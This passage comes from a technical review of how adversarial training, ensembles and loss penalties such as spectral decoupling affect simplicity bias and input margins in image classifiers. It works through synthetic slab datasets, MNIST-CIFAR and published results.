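Where training failed, the networks got 50% of both attacked and unattacked examples right, the same as a network that gives every input the same label. Layers of 2,000 units did no better than layers of 1,000.

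Where adversarial training succeeded, the networks used only the 5-slabs. Redrawing those reduced accuracy to 50%, while redrawing the 7-slabs did not change it. The margin still widened considerably. A classifier that uses a single 5-slab has a margin of 0.05, and one that withstands nearly every attack at 0.25 has to combine most of the ten. Adversarial training therefore recovered about half of the guaranteed 0.50 by combining only simple features.

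### The budgets that would have required complex features

Whether this result shows simplicity bias depends on how much the complex features would have helped at each budget. One comparison classifier adds up the signed distances to the nearest threshold over the ten 5-slabs, like the classifier F for LMS-5. A second uses all 20 coordinates, weights each in proportion to its half-gap, and achieves the guaranteed margin of 0.50. Their robust accuracies follow from the geometry of the slabs.

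| ℓ2 budget | 5-slabs only | All 20 coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.40 | 73% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 41% | 100% |

At perturbation sizes up to 0.25, the complex features could have prevented errors on fewer than one example in 10,000, so even a network with no simplicity bias would have gained almost nothing by learning them. They become useful between about 0.35 and 0.50, but training had already collapsed by that point.

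The collapse is not itself evidence of simplicity bias. At a budget of 0.30, a network could have reached 99.5% with the 5-slabs alone, but training did not find that solution either. Shah and colleagues attribute the failure to optimization problems, which fits these figures. Their conclusion that adversarial training does not mitigate extreme simplicity bias correctly describes the networks they obtained, but they had no working network at the budgets where using the complex features would have made a real difference.

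Lack of capacity does not explain the failures. A single hidden layer of 82 units can compute the classifier that uses all 20 coordinates, and even the narrower networks had 200 units per layer. The figure of 82 comes from the same count as for LMS-5, with three ReLU units for each 5-slab and five for each 7-slab (10 × 3 + 10 × 5 + 2 = 82).

### Why training collapses at large budgets

A large attack budget can make a constant output optimal, as in this example with a one-weight model. Suppose the only example is x = 1 with a positive label, the model outputs θx, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−θx)). An attacker with budget ε can lower the output from θ to θ − ε|θ|. With ε = 0.6, a positive weight still gives an attacked output of 0.4θ, so increasing θ lowers the loss. With ε = 1.2, the attacked output is −0.2θ for a positive weight and 2.2θ for a negative one. Both are below zero, so the loss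 is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that, once the perturbation budget is large enough, setting all the weights of a linear classifier with three or more classes to zero minimizes the adversarial loss. Such a classifier gives every input the same answer. The proof does not extend to neural networks. On AdvMS-(5,7), a constant answer is not optimal for budgets between 0.30 and 0.50, because the classifier that uses all 20 coordinates makes no errors at those budgets.

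A network that starts from random weights may nevertheless get stuck near a constant answer. Suppose it has learned m of the 5-slabs and adds up their signed distances. The average signed distance is 0.14, so the sum averages 0.14m, while the attacker can lower it by ε√m. The average attacked output is on the correct side only if

m > (ε/0.14)².

At a budget of 0.10 one slab is enough, but 0.20 takes three, 0.25 takes four and 0.30 takes five. With fewer slabs, a weak dependence on them raises the average loss above that of a constant answer, so the network would have to learn several slabs at nearly the same time before the loss began to fall. This is a plausible reason for the collapse, though it doesn't predict the exact budget at which the collapse happens. The same argument applies to the complex features, but four of them would be enough at 0.30 because their gaps are wider.

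Liu and colleagues observed a similar difficulty on photographs when they trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10. Over the first 2,000 updates, networks trained with larger perturbation budgets had smaller gradients, their weights stayed closer to their starting values, and their error fell more slowly.

Liu and colleagues also describe how ReLU networks can get permanently stuck during adversarial training. A unit that outputs zero for every input is immune to perturbations, so adversarial training favours such "dead" units. If every unit in a layer dies, the layers after it receive the same values for every input, so the network always gives the same answer. Further training cannot fix this, because no gradient reaches the layers before the dead one. Liu and colleagues found that this usually happens in narrow networks at large perturbation budgets. That is consistent with the results on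 AdvMS-(5,7), where networks with 200 units failed at a smaller budget than those with 1,000, although Shah and colleagues did not report whether any layers had died.

Starting with a small budget may help with both problems. Liu and colleagues raised the budget gradually from zero to its final value. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, this reduced the error under a strong gradient-free attack from 19.6% to about 17% and made training work over a wider range of learning rates. Gradually raising the learning rate instead did not have a similar effect.

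The difference was much larger in experiments by Shaeiri and colleagues. Starting from random weights, they could not sufficiently reduce the adversarial training loss on MNIST at budgets above about 0.35. Changing the architecture, optimizer, learning rate or attack settings did not solve the problem. They then trained a network at 0.4 for five passes after it had already been trained at 0.3. It classified 90% of digits correctly under attack at 0.4, compared with 15% for the network trained only at 0.3. Raising the budget by 0.01 after every pass gave 91%. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not work, so the network had to be robust already. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) later used a similar approach, training at half the budget before moving to larger ones.

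Neither Liu's team nor Shaeiri's used data with known simple and complex features, but their methods could settle the question that AdvMS-(5,7) left open. An experimenter could take the network with 1,000 units per layer trained at 0.25, raise the budget in small steps to 0.45, and redraw the 7-slabs at each step. There are three informative outcomes to distinguish:

- If redrawing the 7-slabs begins to reduce accuracy, the network has started to use complex features once the simple ones no longer suffice.
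- If robust accuracy falls towards 41% while redrawing the 7-slabs still has no effect, simplicity bias persists even when it is costly.
- If accuracy drops to 50% and the network gives a constant answer, the optimization has failed again and the run says little about simplicity bias.

Such an experiment would need strong attacks. Shaeiri and colleagues also trained an MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.5, at which an attacker can turn every pixel the same shade of grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. The network's accuracy still appeared to reach 80% under the attack used in training, because that attack was weak. A PGD attack with smaller and more numerous steps reduced it to 30%, and one that used the gradient's actual values instead of their signs reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The known limits on AdvMS-(5,7) allow a similar check, because no classifier can withstand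 every attack at budgets above 0.50.

### Digits and photographs at a budget of 0.30

Shah and colleagues also used adversarial training on MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset whose images each show a digit stacked on a photograph. They let the attacker change every pixel of the stacked image by up to 0.30. With ordinary training, robust accuracy against this attack was at most 0.1%. Adversarial training raised it to 99.1% for MobileNetV2, 98.1% for DenseNet121 and 98.2% for ResNet50, and all three still classified about 99.9% of unperturbed images correctly.

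This is a very large gain in robustness, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photograph. They conclude that simplicity bias kept the networks from reaching the best possible robust accuracy.

The table that supports this conclusion seems to have a mislabelled column. The "CIFAR10-randomized" accuracies, 49% to 50% for both ordinary and adversarial training, are probably accuracies with the digits redrawn. If redrawing the photographs lowered accuracy this far, the networks would depend on the photographs, which contradicts the paper's text. The label also conflicts with Shah and colleagues' other tests of ordinarily trained networks, where AUC stayed at 1.00 with the photographs redrawn and fell to about 0.5 with the digits redrawn.

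*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) further supports this reading. It reports that networks trained with the same 0.30 budget are between 49.2% and 51.6% accurate when the digits are redrawn.

With the column relabelled, the result shows that the photograph cannot determine the answer when the digit contradicts it. The photograph could still have a weaker influence, which would be visible only in the logits.

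### Could the photograph have helped?

A perturbation budget of 0.30 probably leaves little usable information in a photograph. It is about 76/255, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, at which the best defended model in Bunzel's comparison reached only 75.3% robust accuracy. At 32/255, less than half of 0.30, the best CIFAR-10 result that Shaeiri and colleagues obtained was 16%, where guessing gives 10%, and that network classified only 33% of unperturbed images correctly.

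These figures are for ten classes, and telling cars from trucks might be easier. Shaeiri and colleagues also got their 2020 figures without tuning the networks, so better training could improve on them. But some limits don't depend on training. If no pixel differs by more than 0.60 between two photographs, an attacker with a budget of 0.30 can turn both into the same image. If all of a photograph's pixel values are between 0.2 and 0.8, the attacker can replace it with plain grey. A direct test would be to train a network on only the cars and trucks at 0.30 and see whether its robust accuracy exceeds 50%.

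The norm is another reason to doubt the conclusion. As on unrotated LMS-5, an extra feature widens the guaranteed ℓ∞ margin only if its own gap is wider than that of the feature already in use. The digits have bright strokes on a black background and can withstand large changes, as the robust accuracies of 98% to 99% show. Using the photographs as well could have raised robust accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points, so ignoring them may have been reasonable at this perturbation budget.

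The MNIST-CIFAR result is weaker evidence of simplicity bias than it appears, because the digit is both the simpler feature and almost certainly the more robust one at 0.30. A network that relied on the most robust feature would behave the same way.

### Giving the attacker control of the digit

Tao and colleagues disputed the claim that adversarial training fails on MNIST-CIFAR and attributed the reported failure to the choice of perturbation budget. They let the attacker change each pixel of the digit by up to 1, the full range from black to white, but not change the photograph at all. The attacker could therefore replace a 0 with a 1, or erase the digit.

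| Network | Unaltered test images, ordinary training | Digits redrawn, ordinary training | Unaltered test images, digit-only budget | Digits redrawn, digit-only budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | 49.1% | 91.3% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 48.9% | 89.7% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100.0% | 48.8% | 91.5% | 90.8% |

The networks had learned to classify the photographs, so a network can learn the complex feature even when the digit is present in the training data. But their accuracy is almost the same whether or not the digits are redrawn, which means they had almost entirely stopped using the digits and used the photographs instead. This lowered their accuracy on unaltered images by between 8 and 11 percentage points, because the digit is a more accurate clue than the photograph.

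The method also requires knowing which feature is simple and which pixels contain it. An experimenter who knows this could instead just cover the digits or replace them at random during training. In an ordinary photograph, colour, texture and shape occupy the same pixels, so the attacker has no separate block to overwrite.

Tao and colleagues measured accuracy rather than margin, and ran each experiment once, with 10,000 training images. Their networks probably have a small margin when the whole image can be perturbed, because training never exposed them to perturbed photographs and standard image classifiers are easy to fool. A classifier with a large ℓ2 margin would use both halves of the image, the digit and the photograph. Measuring the smallest perturbation of the whole image that changes the prediction would show whether training with perturbations to only the digit widened or narrowed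 the margin.

### Simple patterns that fit within the budget

Tao's paper mainly studies delusive attacks, in which someone slightly alters correctly labelled training images so that networks trained on them do badly on normal images. One of these attacks is a better test of adversarial training than the stacked images, because its simple feature is weak and covers the same pixels as the photograph.

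For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Tao and colleagues generated one random pattern and added it to all the training images in that class. The pattern changed no pixel by more than 8/255. It is a simple feature, since a linear classifier can detect it by comparing an image with ten fixed templates, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can remove it completely. They then tested ResNet-18 networks on photographs without the patterns:

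| Training method | Trained on normal photographs | Trained on photographs with patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.6% | 10.1% |
| Random noise added to the images | 94.3% | 27.6% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 85.2% | 84.6% |

After ordinary training on the patterned images, the network did no better than guessing once the patterns were gone. Adversarial training recovered almost all the accuracy it achieves on normal photographs. The experimenter only had to choose a perturbation size large enough to erase the pattern but small enough to leave the objects recognizable, without knowing what the pattern looked like or which pixels contained it. Random noise of the same size was much less effective, so the improvement required perturbations aimed at the features the network was using.

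This shows that adversarial training can make a network learn complex features that it neglects under ordinary training. By contrast, the budget of 0.30 on stacked images left the digit intact and probably made the photograph useless. In both cases the networks kept the feature that survived the attack, whether simple or complex.

The pattern experiment is a limited test of simplicity bias. Tao and colleagues added the simple feature themselves, so its effect does not show how often natural photographs contain comparable ones. In a related experiment with an ℓ2 budget, the random patterns did little harm to a DenseNet-121, and the team suggests that this architecture may have a weaker bias towards them. The accuracies above were measured on unattacked test images, so they show which features the networks could use but not how far their decision boundaries were from the data.

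Theory supports the idea that adversarial training selects features by their robustness. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, on data with both robust and non-robust features, ordinary training produces a classifier that relies mainly on the non-robust features and can be fooled by perturbing them. Adversarial training learns the robust features and makes the classifier more resistant to attack. The theorem distinguishes features by how well they withstand perturbations but not by the complexity of the boundary they need, so it does not show whether adversarial training can learn a robust feature that is much harder to learn than a fragile one.

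## How far ensembles widen the margin

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks, usually by averaging them. If the members rely on different features, an attacker has to overcome several features at once. If they all rely on the simplest one, averaging cannot move the boundary away from the data.

### What averaging can add

Suppose each of m networks relies on a different coordinate and outputs that coordinate's signed distance to its nearest threshold. If this distance is always at least γ on the correct side, the average of the networks' outputs has an ℓ2 margin of √m·γ, by the argument used for the classifier F on LMS-5. With γ = 0.1, ten networks have a margin of about 0.32. If all ten rely on the same coordinate, the margin stays at 0.1.

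Members often overlap, and some have larger outputs than others. If aᵢ is the total weight that the ensemble gives to coordinate i, the margin is

γ·(Σaᵢ)/√(Σaᵢ²).

On LMS-5, the formula gives these margins:

| Ensemble | ℓ2 margin |
| --- | --- |
| Any number of members, all using the linear coordinate | 0.10 |
| Nine using the linear coordinate, one using a slab | 0.11 |
| One using the linear coordinate, one using a slab | 0.14 |
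| Ten using ten different coordinates | 0.32 |
| One using the linear coordinate, one averaging all 49 slabs | 0.20 |
| The 49-slab member alone | 0.70 |

A single unusual member among ten adds almost nothing to the margin. Adding a network that uses the linear coordinate to one that uses all 49 slabs cuts the margin from 0.70 to 0.20, because half of the combined output then depends on one coordinate. Giving the slab member 49 times the weight would raise the margin to the full 0.71, but choosing that weight requires knowing that the member uses 49 features. Networks trained to a similar loss have outputs of similar size, so plain averaging weights them about equally.

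Partial overlap also limits the gain from adding members. If linear members have equal margins r and their weight vectors have pairwise cosine similarity ρ, the ensemble's margin is at least r·√(m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)), where m is the number of members. With ρ = 0.5, the guaranteed margin is 1.35 times that of a single member for ten members, and at most about 1.41 times for any number.

With ten members on ten coordinates, majority voting again gives a smaller margin (0.22) than averaging signed distances (0.32). The ℓ∞ margin does not grow if the members use separate input coordinates.

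### Networks trained independently

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles of fully connected networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They kept the training sets small so that each network would fit its training data but make errors on new data.

On MS-5, where all 50 coordinates are equally simple 5-slabs, the networks relied on different slabs. Each reached about 75% test accuracy. Ensembles of five and ten raised this by roughly 15 and 20 percentage points, which is close to what independent errors would produce. If each member is independently right 75% of the time, a majority vote is right 90% of the time with five members and 95% with ten, breaking ties at random.

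Ensembling did not improve accuracy on noisy LMS-7, where half the points were ambiguous along the linear coordinate instead of the usual tenth. A classifier that uses only that coordinate cannot exceed 75% accuracy on this data. Every network relied on it because gradient training favours simple features, and they all misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75%.

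Shah and colleagues measured accuracy in these experiments, so any conclusion about margins is an inference. The inference is safe on noisy LMS-7, because an ensemble that relies on the noisy linear coordinate has a margin of zero regardless of its size. The inference is weaker on MS-5, because averaging can cancel errors from overfitting even when all the members use the same feature. An ensemble could also widen the margin without changing accuracy if there were enough training data for every member to reach 100%.

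If each ensemble member used one slab chosen at random, some members would use the same slab. The margin would typically be about 0.29 with ten members and 0.58 with a hundred, compared with the 0.71 available. A direct test would be to train ten networks on a larger MS-5 sample and search for the smallest perturbation that changes their average output. The same test on LMS-5 should give about 0.1. Mixing architectures probably wouldn't widen the margin on LMS-5, since fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks had nearly the same universal perturbation.

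Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles help in practice by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, without learning complex ones such as shape. If so, ensembles could widen the margin, as adversarial training did on AdvMS-(5,7) by combining simple slabs, but they would not use any margin that the complex features offer.

### Blocking the features that earlier members used

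A more direct approach is to stop later members from using what earlier ones have learned. Morwani and colleagues do this with a method they call OrthoP:

1. Train a network with one hidden layer in the ordinary way.
2. Find the few input directions that dominate its first-layer weights.
3. Remove those directions from every input and train a second network on what remains.
4. Average the two networks' outputs.

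They proved that when data meets the conditions of their earlier theorem, so that the first network depends only on the linear coordinate, the second depends only on the others. The two networks therefore use different features, but a wide margin isn't guaranteed, because the second network might use one slab or many. On LMS-5, the margin is 0.14 if it uses one slab and 0.20 if it uses many, as shown in the table above.

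The experiments compared pairs of networks trained with OrthoP against pairs trained independently. The inputs were 2,048 features from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, rather than pixels. "Separate mistakes" below is the share of the more accurate network's errors that the other network does not make. The correlation is between the two networks' outputs within a class.

| Dataset | Separate mistakes, independent | Separate mistakes, OrthoP | Correlation, independent | Correlation, OrthoP |
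| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagenette, two classes | 4% | 21% | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 7% | 11% | 0.993 | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds | 3% | 15% | 0.997 | 0.94 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0% | 6% | 0.998 | 0.79 |

Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet. The 6% figure for MNIST-CIFAR is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, because networks make few errors on that dataset.

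The OrthoP pairs are clearly more diverse, but their outputs are still strongly correlated. If the networks were linear and their input features were uncorrelated with equal variance within each class, the output correlation would equal ρ in the formula for overlapping members. Combining a pair with a correlation of 0.79 to 0.94 would then widen the guaranteed margin by only 2% to 6%.

When Morwani and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the ResNet features, the OrthoP ensembles kept their accuracy much better than the independent ones. This suggests a larger benefit than the rough estimate does, perhaps because the second network is more robust by itself. However, random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. It measures the margin indirectly for a linear classifier, where noise with standard deviation σ flips the prediction for an input at distance r from the boundary with probability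 Φ(−r/σ), Φ being the standard normal distribution function. A curved boundary may come close to an input in only a few directions, which random noise will rarely hit. Because the noise was added to the features, the test also does not measure how large a change to the image would be needed to flip the prediction.

Yunis blocked directions throughout the network instead of only in the input. After each round of training on MNIST-CIFAR, he took the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix and prevented the next network from using them. He calls this training method projected gradient descent, but it is unrelated to the PGD attack. The first network relied on the digits alone. In later rounds, the error fell below 50% when digits were swapped for those of the other class, and rose above 70% when photographs were swapped.

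The later networks had therefore learned to use the complex feature, though they lost some ordinary accuracy. Yunis did not attack them, and there is reason to doubt that their margins were wide. They learned increasingly fine detail in the digits before they learned to use the photographs, and a small perturbation can probably erase that detail. The √m rule assumes that every member has the same margin. If later members have narrower ones, averaging widens the margin less than the rule predicts and may even leave it narrower than the first network's.

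### Penalizing similar input gradients

The gradient of a network's output with respect to its input shows which parts of the input the network is sensitive to. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained many classifiers at once and added a penalty for gradients that point the same way. The total loss is

Σᵢ (classification loss of model i) + λ·Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ ∇gᵢ(xₖ)·∇gⱼ(xₖ),

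where gᵢ is model i's highest class score, xₖ is a training example and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the models share a feature extractor, xₖ is the extractor's output instead of the image.

This penalty acts on the quantity that determines the margin in the linear approximation. If m models have equal outputs and perpendicular gradients of equal length, the gradient of their average is 1/√m as long as each model's, so the estimated distance to the boundary is √m times as large.

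Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. All four images predicted the label in training, but only one did in each test set. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection, chosen separately for each test set.

| Models trained | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
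| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32, different starting weights only | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8, with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32, with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96, with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that part predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 networks trained from different starting weights used the digit. With the penalty, each of the other three parts was learned by some models, and most models specialized in one part. More models used digits and clothing than the other two parts, so an equal average would lean towards digits and clothing, as in the LMS-5 example with nine linear members and one slab member.

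Teney and colleagues wanted the method to find one good model for unfamiliar data, so they tested ensembles only for comparison. On photographs of activities in unfamiliar places, the penalty raised the accuracy of a 64-model ensemble from 63.1% to 66.1%. Across four tests on unfamiliar visual styles, such as paintings and sketches, it raised average ensemble accuracy from 82.0% to 82.5%.

They leave adversarial robustness for later work, but cite a study by Kariyappa and Qureshi in which a similar method improved it. Attacking such an ensemble needs care because the penalty could cause gradient masking. The penalty is a plain dot product, so it is lowest when the models' gradients point in opposite directions, and opposite gradients cancel when averaged.

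### Training members to disagree

Two networks that use different features give the same answers on the training data, where the features agree. They give different answers when the features conflict. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, use this to train a second network that differs from the first, a method they call D-BAT. The first network is trained normally. The second learns the same labelled data, but its loss also includes a penalty for agreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled inputs:

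−log(p₁(0)·p₂(1) + p₁(1)·p₂(0)),

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and so on. If both networks give 90% to class 1, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives 90% to class 0 instead, it falls to 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that training a second network to disagree with the first on unlabelled inputs can make it use a different feature. In their proof, two binary features, such as colour and shape, always match the label in training. If the first network uses only colour and the unlabelled inputs include all the combinations missing from the training data, the best second network uses only shape. The method therefore needs unlabelled inputs in which the features conflict. They also warn that if the training and unlabelled inputs are easy to tell apart, the second network can learn to disagree only on the unlabelled ones, without learning a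 new feature.

The D-BAT experiments tested pairs of networks on stacked images in which only the lower half predicted the label at test time. With digits above cars and trucks, ordinary training gave 50.0% accuracy. The better D-BAT network reached 73.3% when the unlabelled inputs came from the test distribution, but 58.0% when their lower halves showed other things, such as frogs and cats. With coats and dresses as the lower half, ordinary training gave 52.9%, and the better D-BAT network reached 94.8% and 89.0% in the two corresponding cases. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, D-BAT raised a two-network ensemble's accuracy on images from a new hospital from 80.9% to 91.9% when it used unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 85.9% when it used unlabelled images from a different one.

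These experiments measured accuracy on shifted data, and others measured how well the ensemble recognizes unfamiliar inputs. Neither measures adversarial margin. If an ensemble has two confident members whose outputs are equal in size, an attacker who flips one gets a tie, so the ensemble's margin may be no wider than its weaker member's. In a two-dimensional example much like LMS-5, the D-BAT ensemble gave nearly even probabilities wherever its members disagreed. That could help detect an attack, but it does not mean the ensemble keeps the right answer.

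For that example, Pagliardini and colleagues generated the unlabelled inputs with adversarial perturbations. In a two-class problem, if a perturbation has flipped the first network's prediction, a second network that disagrees with it must give the original label. The second network therefore learns to resist perturbations that fool the first.

### Separating the members' weaknesses

*DVERGE* (2020) turns this idea into a defence against adversarial examples. For each pair of ensemble members, it takes two training images, x and xₛ, and changes xₛ slightly until a chosen layer of one member represents it similarly to x. The changed image still looks like xₛ to a person, but that member may now give it the label of x. The other member then trains on the changed image with the label of xₛ.

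*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives each member's original loss as its ordinary classification loss plus a weighted sum of its losses on images altered to mislead the other members. In practice, the method drops the ordinary loss and trains only on the altered images.

If training succeeds, a perturbation made for one member should fail against the others, but the loss contains no term for the distance to the ensemble's boundary. An attacker who can see the whole ensemble will attack its average output. By the √m rule, even if the members have equal margins and no weakness in common, the ensemble needs a hundred of them to withstand an ℓ2 perturbation ten times as large as one member can. Tests also have to attack the average output, because perturbations made for a single member would overstate the margin.

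### Diversity in larger image and language models

Yunis tried to extend his method to ResNet-18 networks trained on small ImageNet images. He combined the hidden representations of ten networks and trained a linear classifier on them to recognize the 100 classes of another dataset, CIFAR-100.

| Networks | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| Ten, different starting weights only | 29.8% |
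| Ten, earlier directions blocked | 30.4% |
| Ten, penalty for similar representations | 35.7% |

Blocking directions helped little, if at all. Yunis found that the resulting networks' representations of images were about as similar to each other as those of independently trained networks. He thinks the networks relearned the same features in a different arrangement, which would satisfy the constraint on the weights without changing what the network computes.

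The penalty in the last row uses linear CKA, which compares two networks by which pairs of examples each represents as similar. Rearranging the hidden units does not change the CKA value. Training penalized each new network for resembling a randomly chosen earlier one, and this brought a clear improvement.

The same CKA penalty failed for language models. Yunis trained ensembles of six small transformers on simple stories and measured their loss (lower is better) on text from Simple English Wikipedia. Independently trained networks scored 7.68 (±0.02), and five versions of the penalty scored between 7.69 and 7.72. Encouraging different predictions gave 7.66 to 7.69. Putting more weight on words that earlier networks had got wrong or been unsure about gave 7.65 to 7.66. None of these differences is large compared with the variation between runs. Weighting the members by confidence or disagreement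 instead of equally did not help either.

None of these experiments measured a margin. In the language models, the penalty made the hidden representations less similar, but the gradients of the prediction loss at the same layers stayed as similar as before. Yunis concludes that the networks had satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much. If an ensemble's members differ only in their hidden layers, the ensemble has the same decision boundary as any one of them, and so the same input margin. In the image classifiers, however, the gradients did become less similar.

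## Training methods designed to counter simplicity bias

Some methods change the loss or the training procedure so that a single network uses more features. Ordinary regularizers such as dropout and weight decay did not achieve this in Shah and colleagues' slab experiments.

Most of these methods are meant to help with distribution shift, where a feature's relationship to the label changes between training and use. A network can handle such shifts better without gaining any input margin. On LMS-5, for example, a network that switched from the linear coordinate to a single slab would keep working if the linear coordinate became misleading, but its ℓ2 margin would still be 0.1.

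### Spectral decoupling

*Gradient Starvation* proposes replacing weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. Writing mᵢ for yᵢ·f(xᵢ), the loss is

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)·Σᵢ f(xᵢ)².

A network can lower its loss on an example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Relying more on the old feature also enlarges the outputs for examples the network already classifies confidently, which the penalty discourages.

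The formal argument applies to the lazy regime, in which the outputs are linear in the weights θ. The vector of all the mᵢ can then be written as m = Aθ. The derivation starts by rewriting the loss on each example as

log(1 + e^(−m)) = max [H(α) − αm], taken over α between 0 and 1,

where H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α). The maximum is at α = 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is the factor that shrinks an example's gradient in gradient starvation. The next step is to find the best weights for given values of α.

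With weight decay, the best weights are θ = Aᵀα/λ. Substituting them back and following the gradient gives

dα/dt = η[log((1 − α)/α) − AAᵀα/λ],

where η is the learning rate. The matrix AAᵀ usually has non-zero entries off its diagonal, so each example's α depends on the others. Strong feature directions have the most influence on this matrix, which is how they starve the weak ones.

With the logit penalty, the squared outputs add up to the squared length of m, because every label is +1 or −1. If the network can produce any combination of outputs on the training set, the best choice is m = α/λ, and the equation becomes

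dα/dt = η[log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ].

The matrix cancels out, so each α evolves independently. In a demonstration with two examples, strengthening one feature direction reduced the response to the other under weight decay but not under spectral decoupling.

The cancellation does not guarantee a wide input margin. At the optimum, every example satisfies λm = 1/(1 + eᵐ), which gives m ≈ 3.4 for λ = 0.01. The penalty therefore favours outputs of equal size on all training examples, but any feature that predicts the label can produce them. On LMS-5, a network could multiply x₁ by 10, limit the result to between −1 and 1, and multiply again by 3.4. This solution, which training might not find, takes two ReLU units and minimizes the loss on every example, but its ℓ2 margin is only 0.1.

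The theory also decouples directions in the matrix A, which are not the same as input coordinates. The earlier logistic regression on the single example (a, 1) has only one direction, so there is nothing to decouple. With a = 3 and weights that start at zero, the second coordinate contributes 0.34 to the output under the logit penalty and 0.52 under weight decay.

### Results on images

The team restored the curved boundary between the two crescents, and also used PGD with a budget of 0.05 to attack four-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

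| Dataset | Unperturbed, ordinary training | Unperturbed, spectral decoupling | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, spectral decoupling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 30.1% (±2.1) | 67.7% (±1.5) |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.2% | 70.5% | 14.3% (±2.0) | 24.9% (±1.9) |

These gains are large and involve no loss of ordinary accuracy. However, the team chose λ to maximize the average of ordinary and attacked accuracy. That selection would favour a value that made the attack fail without widening the margin just as readily as one that widened it.

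The CIFAR-10 result would be surprising if 0.05 is an ℓ∞ budget on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. This small network had no adversarial training, and the 98 adversarially trained models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 53.4% at only 8/255. An ℓ2 budget of 0.05 would be far smaller, since spreading it evenly over a CIFAR image changes each value by less than a quarter of a brightness step.

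The evidence is clearer that spectral decoupling can make a network use an additional feature. In Coloured MNIST, a network must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images, and 25% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digits can reach at most 75% accuracy. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, although it was tuned using the test distribution. When an image contained only colour, the networks trained with and without spectral decoupling both followed the colour, but the one trained with it was much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

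### Can logit penalties mislead an attack?

Before spectral decoupling, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed logit squeezing, a closely related defence that also penalizes large logits. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that logit squeezing made adversarial examples harder for gradient methods to find without making the network truly robust. They also warned that results under PGD depend heavily on the attack's settings.

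Later work was more favourable. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that can exceed those of adversarial training in both robustness and ordinary accuracy. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, Summers and Dinneen (2019) tested logit penalties with gradient-free attacks and gradient attacks of up to 1,000 steps, and recommended adding the penalties to other defences. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) cites earlier findings that logit squeezing seems mainly to mask gradients, though it helps slightly against gradient-free attacks. It also reports that logit penalties can make adversarially trained networks more robust, based on its own tests, which included two gradient-free attacks.

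The two-unit solution for LMS-5 shows how gradient masking could happen with spectral decoupling. Its output is constant wherever x₁ is more than 0.1 from zero, so its gradient is zero at almost every training example. But the penalty also keeps m near 3.4, which prevents the rounding errors that can mask the gradients of overconfident networks. Masking could therefore bias the comparison in either direction.

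A defence's measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a defence that masks parts of the input. It strongly resisted standard gradient attacks but had almost no accuracy under APGD-DLR, a version of PGD whose loss uses ratios of the gaps between logits. Adding a penalty on the variance of the logits, and optionally a term that keeps predictions consistent across altered views of an image, substantially improved accuracy under APGD-DLR but reduced robustness to the other attacks.

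These studies tested penalties related to spectral decoupling, so they do not refute its CIFAR results. But they do mean that accuracy under PGD alone cannot show whether a penalty widened the margin or only made adversarial examples harder to find. A better comparison would add gradient-free attacks and APGD-DLR. Training with the penalty on LMS-5, where the available margin is known, would test the explanation more directly.

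### Margin-control losses

Puli and colleagues interpret spectral decoupling differently. They point out that it still works on their linear shortcut example, even though the example violates an assumption of the gradient-starvation theory. They explain that the penalty encourages equal outputs, which agrees with the optimum derived above and favours the stable coordinate.

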